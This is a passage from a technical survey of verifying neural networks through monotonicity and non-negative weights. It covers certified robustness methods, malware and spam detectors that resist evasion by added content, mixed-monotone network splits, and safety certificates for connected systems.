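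A convex score also restricts the shape of the classes, since the inputs with a score of zero or less always form a convex set. If one class surrounds the other in a ring, the score can be positive on the ring but not on the inner class alone. To remove this restriction, Pfrommer and colleagues first apply a fixed feature map, such as

φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|)

where μ is the average of the data, and then apply a convex network to the result. The certified radius must be divided by the largest factor by which the map can stretch a change. For this map, the factor is at most 1 for boxes, √2 for Euclidean distance and 2 for the sum of all changes.

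Pfrommer and colleagues tested these feature-convex networks on pairs of similar image classes and on Malimg, a collection of malware files converted to images. When the limit was on the sum of all changes to an input, the networks' certified radii were similar to or larger than those of the other methods. On Malimg, they were about 100 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Each pixel represents one byte, so a radius of r means that changing any r bytes cannot hide the malware. They add that this has little immediate practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes.

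For boxes and Euclidean distance, the radii were comparable to those of other methods but not the largest. Boxes are difficult because the formula divides by the sum of all slopes, which tends to grow with the number of pixels.

The method is very fast because each certificate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Average times per input, in seconds, were:

| Method | Digits 3 and 8 | Malimg | Cats and dogs |
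|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 |
| Randomised smoothing (Gaussian noise) | 2.16 | 111.9 | 5.78 |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.09 | 6.14 | 9.13 |

The times for α,β-CROWN are for checking a single radius, and Pfrommer and colleagues gave it a smaller network to keep the computation manageable.

The network is less accurate on harder images, and without the feature map it classified only 73.4% of the cat and dog training images correctly. Convexity itself does not explain the low accuracy. No cat image in the training set is a weighted average of the dog images, or the reverse, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove that an input-convex network with 100% training accuracy therefore exists. They leave finding one as an open problem.

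### Proving monotonicity after training

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* puts no sign constraints on the weights. It trains an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty for negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random inputs in each training step. These samples can miss a violation, so the method then checks exactly whether the trained network is monotonic. If the check fails, it makes the penalty ten times as large and starts training again.

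For a network with one hidden layer, the slope with respect to input ℓ is

Σᵢ aᵢwᵢℓzᵢ

where wᵢℓ is the weight from the input to neuron i, aᵢ is the neuron's output weight, and zᵢ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. A mixed-integer program finds the smallest slope over the whole input domain. If it is at least zero, the network is monotone in that input.

On [0, 2], the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) computes min(x, 1). Its slope is z₁ − z₂, where zᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. The slope would be negative only if the second neuron were on and the first off, which cannot happen for any x. The program therefore proves that the network is monotone despite its negative weight.

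Deeper networks make this check much harder because the slope contains a product of switches for every path. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths from each input, and according to the paper, solvers will probably fail to check such a network within a time limit such as an hour. Its method therefore splits a deep network into blocks of two weight layers, trains every block to be monotone and checks each separately. This can reject a monotone network whose blocks are not all monotone. Checking a two-layer network with 100 neurons in the first layer took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer.

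The trained networks contain many paths whose weights have a negative product:

| Network | Paths | Negative paths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 42,972 | 43% |
| B | 400 | 113 | 28% |
| C | 160 | 47 | 29% |
| D | 50,000 | 21,344 | 43% |

Checking the signs alone would reject all four networks. The exact check only has to be run once, and then every query about a single score on a box needs only two evaluations.

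Compared with non-negative networks of the same structure, the extra freedom raised accuracy from 67.3% to 68.8% on COMPAS and from 64.7% to 66.3% on chest X-rays, but only from 65.1% to 65.2% on loan defaults. But the non-negative sigmoid networks in the earlier table did at least as well on COMPAS and loan defaults without any such check. Non-negative ReLU networks may therefore lose some accuracy because of their convexity, not the sign constraint itself.

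## Malware detectors that added content cannot fool

An attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless has to keep it working. Removing code may break it, but adding code that never runs usually does not. Spammers can likewise append ordinary words to a message. These additive attacks can be of any size, so a certified radius is of little use against them, but a monotone detector resists them all.

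### One evaluation covers every addition

Suppose a detector describes each file by a list of features, such as imported functions, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Adding content can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. Every file that an attacker can make from x by adding content therefore lies in a box whose lower corner is x itself. A monotone score F is lowest at that corner, so every enlarged version x′ satisfies

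F(x′) ≥ F(x)

If the detector flags a file x, it also flags every file x′ made by adding content to x. Evaluating the detector once on x and getting a detection therefore proves that it detects every x′, so there is no need to run a verifier.

A detector might score files as 2m − 1.5g, where m marks a suspicious feature and g a harmless one, and flag scores of at least 1. Malware with m alone scores 2, but adding g lowers its score to 0.5, so the detector misses it. If weights cannot be negative, the lowest weight training can give g is zero, so adding g cannot lower the score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that harmless features in the training data then affect only the bias, which sets how much suspicious evidence the detector requires. A file with no features counts as benign.

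In an ordinary feed-forward network, making only the last layer's weights non-negative is not enough. Fleshman and colleagues write that the guarantee needs only non-negative weights and inputs in the last layer, but an input such as ReLU(m − g) is never negative and still falls from 1 to 0 when g is added. Their own implementation constrains every layer. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested an Android malware detector and found that their strongest attack always evaded it when only the output layer was constrained, and never did when all weights were non-negative. *Mal2GCN* (2021) also reports that both parts of its network need the constraint, in a detector that analyses a program's function calls as a graph.

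### Tests on programs and email

Fleshman and colleagues studied two malware detectors for Windows programs. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and the N-gram model is a logistic regression whose features record which six-byte sequences occur in the file. The researchers trained both on 2 million files and tested them on 80,000. They also trained spam filters on two public collections of 37,822 and 75,419 emails, using the presence of the 10,000 most common words as features. In every test, the attacker knew the model's weights and could only add content.

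| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| N-gram | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

Added content easily fooled the ordinary models. Seven added words got every spam message past the 2006 filter, and four were enough for the 2007 filter. MalConv still caught 4.6% of files, but only because its output for them rounded to exactly 1, which left the attack with no gradient to follow.

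The constraint made the malware detectors miss more malware, but their alarms stayed about as reliable. The share of malicious files that MalConv detected fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. The constraint hurt the 2006 spam filter far more, raising its error rate from 3.5% to 17.4%.

In theory, no file should have evaded the non-negative MalConv, but 0.6% did because of a flaw in how it represents files. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding symbol. Training had made that symbol count slightly as evidence of malware, probably because malicious files were shorter on average. Appended content replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the padding symbol's representation to zero. According to *Mal2GCN*, later studies also evaded non-negative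 MalConv by appending content.

### Choosing features that only go up

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose their features with this problem in mind. They went through the features of an earlier detector and asked which ones an attacker could cheaply change, and in which direction. They dropped those that were easy to change both ways, such as network addresses, and rewrote others:

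- A valid signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing.
- An attacker can easily switch between packers, tools that hide a program's contents. One feature therefore records whether the file uses any packer at all.
- Counts of file operations become yes-or-no features such as "opened at least 32 files", which extra operations cannot switch off.

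About 100,000 of the 200,000 features remained. Incer and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and constrained the total to be monotone. Their data covered 1.1 million programs, which they labelled malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged them. They trained on scans from before a given date and tested on the 40,000 that followed. Averaged over five dates, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of benign programs. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.9% of benign programs.

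Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It combines the effects of making the classifier monotone and of giving it only half the features, which they did not measure separately. They also ran no attacks, so the security claim rests on their judgement of what attackers can easily change.

Pairing a monotone classifier with a second classifier, and flagging a program if either one did, recovered most of the loss. One such pair detected about 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. Its monotone classifier alone caught 56%, and the guarantee that added content cannot prevent detection covers only those programs.

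Some of these features come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotone networks to the log of a running program, where each new line can raise the estimated probability of malware but not lower it. Nothing later in the log can reverse an alarm, so the detector can raise one before the program finishes.

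### How much of the cost comes from the network

Monotonicity does not always cost this much. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, compared several monotone models on spam accounts and spam links on Twitter. They required monotonicity only in selected features, in either direction. For example, an account should look less suspicious the more followers it has, because followers are expensive to buy. Each entry gives the detection rate and the false-positive rate:

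| Model | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 86.4% at 2.5% | 98.8% at 2.9% |
| Non-negative neural network | 78.3% at 2.5% | 98.0% at 6.9% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 87.0% at 2.3% | 99.0% at 1.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 86.7% at 2.7% | 99.4% at 1.7% |
| Verified monotone rules | 83.2% at 3.2% | 96.3% at 3.5% |

The trees lost almost nothing, while the network lost 8 points on spam accounts and more than doubled its false alarms on spam links. So much of the network's loss comes from how it achieves monotonicity. Its ReLUs make the score convex as well as monotone, which may explain part of the gap. The third task, detecting websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, was easier. The non-negative network caught 99.7% of these sites and the ordinary one caught 100%, both at a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

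The last row of the table is Chen and colleagues' own method, which does use a verifier. It builds a set of if-then rules, searches for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity, retrains the rules to fix that pair, and repeats until the search finds no violations. Training took a median of 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees. The extra training time is hard to justify for monotonicity alone, because the monotone trees did better. But the method can also enforce other properties, such as that changing one easily changed feature never overturns a confident detection. A model with five properties enforced at once detected 81.6% of spam accounts at a false-positive rate of 2.4%.

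### Features that added content can lower

For the spam-account data, Chen and colleagues require the score to rise with one feature, the share of an account's tweets that contain links. If 10 of an account's 20 tweets contain links, posting 20 more without links lowers the share from 50% to 25%. The score can then fall even though the account has only added content.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) state the two conditions that together guarantee safety: no change available to the attacker lowers any feature, and the score never falls when features rise. Histograms break the first condition because each entry is a proportion, like the share of links. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, contains such histograms.

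To measure the effect, Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER with 40 features they chose for being hard to lower. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples per model. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one (50% is guessing), and "resisted" is the share of samples that no attack got past the detector.

| Model | AUC, 40 features | Resisted | AUC, EMBER | Resisted |
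|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone models were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones, so the constraint does not help when the features are wrong. On the 40 chosen features, both networks resisted all eight attacks, but the ordinary network's AUC was 21 points higher. Only the monotone network has a proof, but these attacks give no evidence that the proof justifies the lower AUC. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how many threats either network would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

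Gimenez and colleagues also propose learning suitable features. Suppose an attacker can replace one function call with an equivalent one. The count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, so a monotone score of the two counts may fall. Their sum stays the same. Their method, ERDALT, puts a linear layer L in front of a monotone network and trains it so that

L(δ) ≥ 0

for every known change δ that an attack makes to the features. Because L is linear, the effects of successive changes add up, and no sequence of them can lower the monotone network's inputs. L itself may have negative weights. On EMBER, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of samples. Its guarantee covers only the changes known during training.

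### Keeping negative weights where they do no harm

The most recent of these studies, by Herzog and colleagues, constrains far fewer weights. Their detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. A fixed language model turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small network with weights of either sign reduces each list to 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value across all strings, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a string can never lower a maximum, so it cannot lower the score. In an ordinary network, the first layer sums the contributions of all features, and a harmless feature can cancel a suspicious one.

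Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, trained on those from 2021 and tested on 30 later months, updating each detector monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. Their strongest attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. They report F1, which combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Detector | F1 without attack | Evasion by the strongest attack |
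|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5% | 100% |
| Same, non-negative output layer | 17.5% | 100% |
| Same, all weights non-negative | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets without the sign constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

About 9.5% of the test apps were malware, so a detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of about 17%. The fully non-negative network had a lower F1.

Monotone detectors inevitably lose some accuracy. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, any monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues find that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings and 3% when it can use any string. Describing each file in more detail therefore reduces this loss.

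Whether MalSets is worth its loss of almost 10 points depends on how often attacks happen. Herzog and colleagues also ran a test in which the attacker modified all malware and the modified apps were included in the monthly updates. The version without the sign constraint learned from these apps and reached an F1 of 36.7%, or 30.3% when the attacker also tried to keep its apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets scored 38.4% in both cases.

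### What an attacker can still do

The guarantee does not cover changes that remove or rewrite features. Herzog and colleagues note that both are feasible but do not test them. Packing, for example, can hide a program's original contents from a detector that only reads the file. Fleshman and colleagues say the usual response is to analyse the program while it runs, and argue that forcing attackers to use methods that take more effort is valuable in itself.

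An attacker may also tamper with the training data by adding features typical of malware to benign files. The detector may then learn to ignore those features, and monotonicity does not prevent this. The guarantee also covers only malware that the detector already catches. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier of Incer and colleagues missed 38% of malware before anyone tried to evade it.

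### Why images are different

An image attacker can darken pixels as easily as brighten them, so the original picture is in the middle of the box of possible changes instead of at its lower corner. Detecting the original therefore does not prove that the darker versions will be detected.

Having many classes creates a second difficulty. An attacker can make a network call a cat a potato by raising the potato score without changing the cat score. Non-negative weights do not prevent this, because the prediction depends on the difference between the scores. Suppose a hidden neuron has weight 2 into one class and −1 into the other. Adding 1 to both weights gives 3 and 0, which are non-negative, and shifts both scores equally. This changes neither the predicted class nor the probabilities from softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities.

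Fleshman and colleagues therefore replaced softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class and constrained only the final fully connected layers. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.6% on MNIST and from 92.3% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10. The fully non-negative sigmoid networks described earlier reached only about 40% on CIFAR-10. But because the earlier layers are unconstrained, the scores are not monotone in the pixels, so the additive guarantee does not hold even for an attacker who only brightens pixels.

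The constraint made it harder for an attacker to push a network into a chosen wrong class. A moderately strong method could not do this with more than about 30% confidence on either network. On CIFAR-10, the non-negative network's average confidence on normal images was 93.8%, and rejecting every answer with 40% confidence or less would have lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. However, the network was easier to fool when the attacker accepted low confidence. The constraint gave no protection when the attacker would accept any wrong class, even against a weak single-step attack, and stronger methods such as projected gradient descent also defeated it for chosen classes.

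## Networks built as the difference of two monotone parts

A monotone score suits malware detection, but most functions that networks learn rise in some places and fall in others. Many of them are still the difference of two monotone functions. Suppose f = g − h, where neither g nor h ever falls when an input rises. On a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, g is at least g(l) and h is at most h(u), so f is at least g(l) − h(u). The same reasoning gives an upper bound:

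g(l) − h(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(u) − h(l)

Control theorists call such a function mixed-monotone. Evaluating both parts at both corners takes about as much work as running the whole network twice. The bounds are usually too wide because they combine g at one corner with h at the other, so the distance between them is the rise of g across the box plus the rise of h.

### Every ReLU network has a split

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes how to turn any ReLU network into two streams with non-negative weights whose difference is the original output. Suppose the values entering a layer are p − q, where p and q are both increasing functions of the input. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the sizes of the negative ones, so that W = W⁺ − W⁻. The weighted sums are then P − Q, with

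P = W⁺p + W⁻q + b

Q = W⁺q + W⁻p

Both P and Q are increasing. The activation preserves this form, because

ReLU(P − Q) = max(P, Q) − Q

and the larger of two increasing functions is increasing. Repeating the step for every layer splits the whole network.

Non-negative weights therefore do not limit what a pair of streams can represent, but the resulting output bounds may be loose. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [0, 1]² splits into max(x₁, x₂) − x₂. Each part ranges from 0 at the corner (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), so bounding the parts separately gives [−1, 1] for their difference. IBP on the original neuron gives the exact range, [0, 1].

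### Two splits of the same function

A function has many splits, and their enclosures differ in size. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

| g | h | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2·max(x − 1, 0) | [−2, 2] |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | [−1, 1] |
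| True range | | [0, 1] |

The first split adds max(x − 1, 0) to both parts of the second. This term cancels in f, but it increases by 1 across the box, so the enclosure extends 1 further on each side.

If g and h are both non-negative ReLU networks, [−2, 2] is the best possible result. To the left of 1, f has slope 1, so g needs a slope of at least 1 there. Because g is convex, its slope cannot decrease, so h needs a slope of at least 2 to the right of 1 to make f fall. g and h therefore each rise by at least 2. The better split uses min(x, 1), which is concave, so a network meant to find tight splits needs activations that level off.

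### The smallest possible enclosure

Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no split of f gives an enclosure narrower than the total variation of f over the box. The total variation is defined using chains of inputs in the box, where each input is at least as large as the one before in every coordinate. It is the largest sum of absolute changes in f from one input to the next along any such chain.

Between two neighbouring inputs in a chain, g and h can only rise, so f changes by at most the rise of g plus the rise of h. Over the whole chain, the changes in f add up to at most the total rise of g plus the total rise of h, which is the width of the enclosure.

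Some split always reaches this bound. Let V(x) be the total variation of f between the lower corner and x, and set

g = (V + f)/2 and h = (V − f)/2

The difference g − h is f, and both g and h are increasing because V grows by at least as much as f changes in either direction. In the example, V(x) = x, and the formulas give g = min(x, 1) and h = max(x − 1, 0). The second split in the table is therefore the best, even though its enclosure is twice as wide as the true range.

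ReLU(x₁ − x₂) also has a total variation of 2 on [0, 1]², since its value goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 along the chain (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1). No split can match the exact range that IBP computes for this neuron.

A more general decomposition gives exact bounds for the neuron f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It is a function d(x, y) that rises with x, falls with y and equals f(x) when y = x. For inputs between l and u, d(l, u) is a lower bound on f and d(u, l) is an upper bound. Here, d(x, y) = ReLU(x₁ − y₂) gives exactly [0, 1]. IBP computes a decomposition of this kind for any network with increasing activations, using the opposite end of the interval wherever a weight is negative.

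Exact decompositions exist too, but they can be hard to compute. For a function f of one input, d(x, y) can be the lowest value of f between x and y when x ≤ y, and the highest value otherwise. Evaluating this d requires the range of f, which is what the verifier is meant to compute. According to *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions* (2023), decompositions that one can evaluate are usually less tight. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) constructs the tightest decomposition for every system of the type in its title.

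### Training a network to have a tight split

Fingerhut and colleagues train g and h directly, as two networks with non-negative weights. Each has 32 neurons per hidden layer, divided equally among ReLU, its concave mirror image −ReLU(−z), and tanh. A network with several outputs has a separate g and h for each output.

To keep the weights non-negative, the network uses the absolute values of unconstrained parameters. A preliminary test instead set negative weights to zero every 30 passes through the data. After 120 passes, 32.3% of the weights were exactly zero, and R², the share of the variation in the target values that the network explains, had dropped from 0.98 to 0.76. The starting weights also have to be smaller than usual, because non-negative weights do not cancel and the usual scaling would make the sums entering a layer of n neurons too large by a factor of √n.

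The training loss is

squared prediction error + β × width of the enclosure

for boxes of a chosen radius around training inputs. Since the width is a formula in the weights, ordinary gradient descent can reduce it. The constant β controls how much the width counts.

The researchers tested the penalty on two tasks. One is the curve sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x on [−3, 3], which has six turning points, and the other is predicting the levels of two connected water tanks. The enclosure ratio is the width of the enclosure divided by the width of the true range, which they estimated from samples, so 1 is exact:

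| β | Curve: R² | Curve: enclosure ratio | Tanks: R² | Tanks: enclosure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.821 | 1.000 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.024 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removes almost all the looseness without reducing accuracy on the curve. Once the enclosure is exact, a larger penalty can shrink it only by flattening the function, which reduces accuracy.

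Without the penalty, the constrained networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary ones of the same size, with R² at most 0.011 lower. On easy tasks, however, a small drop in R² can mean a large relative increase in error. On the curve, with four layers, R² is 0.9998 for the ordinary network and 0.9895 for the constrained one, so the share of variance left unexplained rises from 0.02% to about 1%. With two layers, the constrained network is slightly more accurate.

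### Depth helps instead of hurting

Fingerhut and colleagues then compared verifiers on constrained networks trained on the curve without the penalty. Zonotope propagation encloses each layer's values in a zonotope, which preserves some of the connections between neurons that a box loses. These are the enclosure ratios for boxes of radius 0.05:

| Layers | Two corners (same as IBP) | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
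|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.053 | 1.441 | 1.264 | 1.002 |

Zonotopes and CROWN add some error at every layer, so they get looser with depth. The corner method adds none, and its looseness depends only on the split into g and h that training produces. This split is poor in shallow networks. In a separate set of ten two-layer networks, the corner method's ratio averaged 5.92, against 1.08 for zonotopes. This is likely because, with one hidden layer, only the tanh neurons can start flat, rise and level off again, so g and h share slopes that cancel in f but widen the enclosure. Deeper networks can also build such ramps from the other two activations.

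Which enclosure is narrower also depends on the size of the box. As the box grew, the corner enclosure became narrower than the zonotope enclosure at a median radius of 1 with three layers and 0.04 with eight.

At eight layers, the two corner evaluations were 256 times faster than CROWN and 20,600 times faster than α-CROWN, which took 4.3 seconds per box. IBP gives the same enclosure for these networks because all weights before the final subtraction are non-negative. It was 11 times slower than the two evaluations, though the measurements do not show how much of that was software overhead. IBP was still about 23 times faster than CROWN, so much of the speed advantage was already available from IBP. The new design adds a network for which IBP is tight.

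Two evaluations can give tighter bounds than IBP when monotonicity does not come from the weight signs. Fingerhut and colleagues also built g and h as mixed-sign networks with limited steepness, each added to a linear function steep enough to make the sum increasing. IBP's enclosure for these networks was 1.49 times as wide as the corner enclosure with two layers and 1.15 times as wide with eight, but the networks' R² on the curve fell to 0.75 at eight layers.

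The paper's most dramatic comparison, on a function of 100 inputs, is less reliable. The ratio was 1.167 for the corner enclosure and 360 for zonotopes, but the two methods were applied to different networks. The corner enclosure was applied to a constrained network trained with β = 0.05, and the zonotopes to a network trained without constraints or a penalty. The unconstrained network also had an R² below 0.9, which is too low for comparing methods under the appendix's criterion. With 20 inputs, where both networks were accurate enough, the ratios were 1.07 for the corner enclosure and 1.77 for zonotopes.

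Predictions over many time steps, where each enclosure becomes the next input box, call for similar caution. On the water tanks, the corner enclosure stayed close to the true set. With eight layers, the median zonotope enclosure for an unconstrained network exceeded 10⁶ after 11 steps, even though the true set was shrinking. But the tanks are an easy case for monotone networks, because raising one water level never lowers a later one.

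These tests all use regression tasks. The method would extend to classifiers, since the margin between two scores g₁ − h₁ and g₂ − h₂ is (g₁ + h₂) − (h₁ + g₂), which is also a difference of monotone parts. But computing the exact minimum of this margin is NP-hard, as the earlier comparison of two non-negative scores showed, so the corner enclosure cannot always be exact. If each score has its own pair of networks, the scores also share no hidden neurons, so nothing cancels when one is subtracted from another.

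### Splitting a network after training

Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, applies the same theory to ordinary trained networks. The method needs bounds on the network's slopes over the box. For one input, suppose the slope is never below −c, with c ≥ 0. Then f(x) + cx is increasing, and

f(x) = (f(x) + cx) − cx

is a difference of two increasing functions. The corners give the bounds f(l) − c(u − l) and f(u) + c(u − l). With several inputs, Meyer treats each one as increasing or decreasing according to the midpoint of its slope range, and adds a correction only if the range includes slopes of the opposite sign.

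When every slope has a known sign, the correction vanishes and the bounds are exact. For example, the slope bounds show that the earlier margin 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂) rises with both inputs on [−1, 1]², despite its negative weight. Meyer's method therefore finds the true range by evaluating two corners, which neither IBP nor the optimised lines found. The bounds can be loose when the sign is unknown. For 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], the slope lies between −1 and 1, so c = 1 and the result is [−2, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

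Slope bounds for a whole deep network can be very wide. Treating each layer separately gives tighter slope bounds but, like IBP, ignores that a layer's inputs all depend on the same network input. Meyer therefore applies the method to every run of consecutive layers and keeps the tightest bounds. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs.

Meyer compared this method with IBP and four tools that bound neurons by linear functions of the input: ReluVal, Neurify, VeriNet and CROWN. All were re-implemented in Matlab, without the steps that split the input box. The test used 250 MNIST images at a radius of 0.03 and ReLU networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer. The table gives the share of images for which Meyer's bounds were at least as tight:

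| Hidden layers | IBP | ReluVal | Neurify | VeriNet and CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 80.0% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 74.8% | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 100% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 15.6% |

Meyer's method produced bounds 10 to 1,000 times tighter than IBP's, but its advantage over the other tools shrank with depth. With six hidden layers, it took 69 seconds per image, compared with 10 for CROWN and 0.03 for VeriNet.

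On a sigmoid network with six hidden layers, VeriNet and CROWN returned no result for any image because the exponential in the sigmoid's slope overflowed. Meyer attributes the overflow to very loose intermediate bounds. But the failure persisted at a radius 1,000 times smaller, which suggests that the numerical implementation was at least partly responsible.

The method performed less well on randomly generated networks. On 10,000 small networks, it was strictly tighter than IBP in 71% to 79% of cases, depending on the activation. On 1,000 large ones, with 500 to 1,000 inputs, it was never strictly tighter than IBP and took roughly 2,000 times as long. When boxes are wide and have many dimensions, the signs of most slopes are unknown, so the corrections probably outweigh the benefit of using corners.

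The method's main strength is that it handles almost any activation. A user supplies only the function, its derivative and the points where the derivative is lowest and highest. The method works for SiLU, which VeriNet and CROWN could not handle in the form that Meyer tested.

### Splitting an activation that dips

Another way to handle SiLU and GELU is to split the activation itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, do this by collecting the activation's rises in one function and its falls in another. For an activation a with slope a′,

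a₊(z) = a(0) + ∫₀ᶻ max(a′(t), 0) dt

a₋(z) = ∫₀ᶻ max(−a′(t), 0) dt

Both functions are increasing, and a = a₊ − a₋. For SiLU, the two parts meet at the bottom of its dip:

| Range of z | a₊(z) | a₋(z) |
|---|---|---|
| below −1.278 | −0.278 | −0.278 − SiLU(z) |
| above −1.278 | SiLU(z) | 0 |

Each SiLU neuron then becomes two neurons with increasing activations. The next layer applies its old weights W to the output of the first neuron in each pair and −W to the output of the second, so the network computes exactly the same function.

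The split can still loosen the bounds. On [−3, 0], a₊ ranges from −0.278 to 0 and a₋ from −0.136 to 0. Bounding them separately gives [−0.278, 0.136] for SiLU, whose true maximum on this interval is 0. The repaired version of IBP described earlier gives exact bounds for this neuron.

Li and colleagues reduce the looseness by searching over individual inputs instead of propagating one large box. They cut each neuron's input interval into segments and enclose the activation between two step functions. With narrow enough segments, the search reaches a definite answer whenever the minimum margin is nonzero. The method targets Ising machines, hardware that searches for good settings of a limited number of two-state elements, so it encodes the choice among 64 segments with 6 binary variables instead of 64. The main experiments use ReLU, hard tanh and sigmoid networks, none of which need the split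 into two monotone parts.

### Safety certificates for connected systems

The same separation of signs works for physical systems made of connected parts. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* considers systems in which each part is monotone but the connections may reverse signs. One example is

next x₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂

next x₂ = −0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.9

Raising x₁ lowers the next value of x₂, so the system is not monotone. If the second part instead receives w = −x₁, its rule becomes 0.3w + 0.4x₂ + 0.9, which increases in both w and x₂, and the minus sign moves into the connection between the parts. This rewriting works if the effect of each variable on each other variable never changes sign.

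To prove safety, the method trains a small non-negative tanh network Bᵢ for each part. The sum B of these networks must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step of the system may take B from zero or below to a positive value. Such a function is called a barrier certificate because it guarantees that the system never reaches an unsafe state from a starting state.

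Monotonicity reduces these conditions to finitely many checks. The method divides the possible states and inputs of each part into boxes. For a starting box, it checks Bᵢ at the upper corner, where Bᵢ is highest, and for an unsafe box, at the lower corner. For a step from a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, the condition is

Bᵢ(next state from u) ≤ λBᵢ(l) + Zᵢ

where λ is a non-negative constant and the first term also uses the upper corner of the input box. The left side is the highest value that Bᵢ can take after the step, and Bᵢ(l) is the lowest value before it. The terms Zᵢ let one part's value rise if others compensate. A separate matrix condition on the connections ensures that the Zᵢ never add up to more than zero, so if B starts at zero or below, it stays there.

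The method needs only each part's behavior at the corners, so it works without equations for the parts, though it assumes that they are monotone. In the largest test, on a ring of genes in which each activates the next and the last suppresses the first, it certified 5 genes in 0.4 minutes from 310 samples and 50 genes in 15 minutes from 3,100 samples. Every gene starts with a level between 0 and 0.2. The proved property is fairly weak because a state counts as unsafe only if all the genes are between 0.8 and 1 at once, so the certificate does not rule out a high level in a single gene.

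## Training that pushes ordinary networks towards easy sign patterns

The malware detectors and the monotone-difference networks have sign constraints built into their design. Another option is to leave the weights unconstrained and change the training objective so that an ordinary network ends up with little cancellation. IBP is then exact or nearly exact on the trained network.

### When IBP is exact

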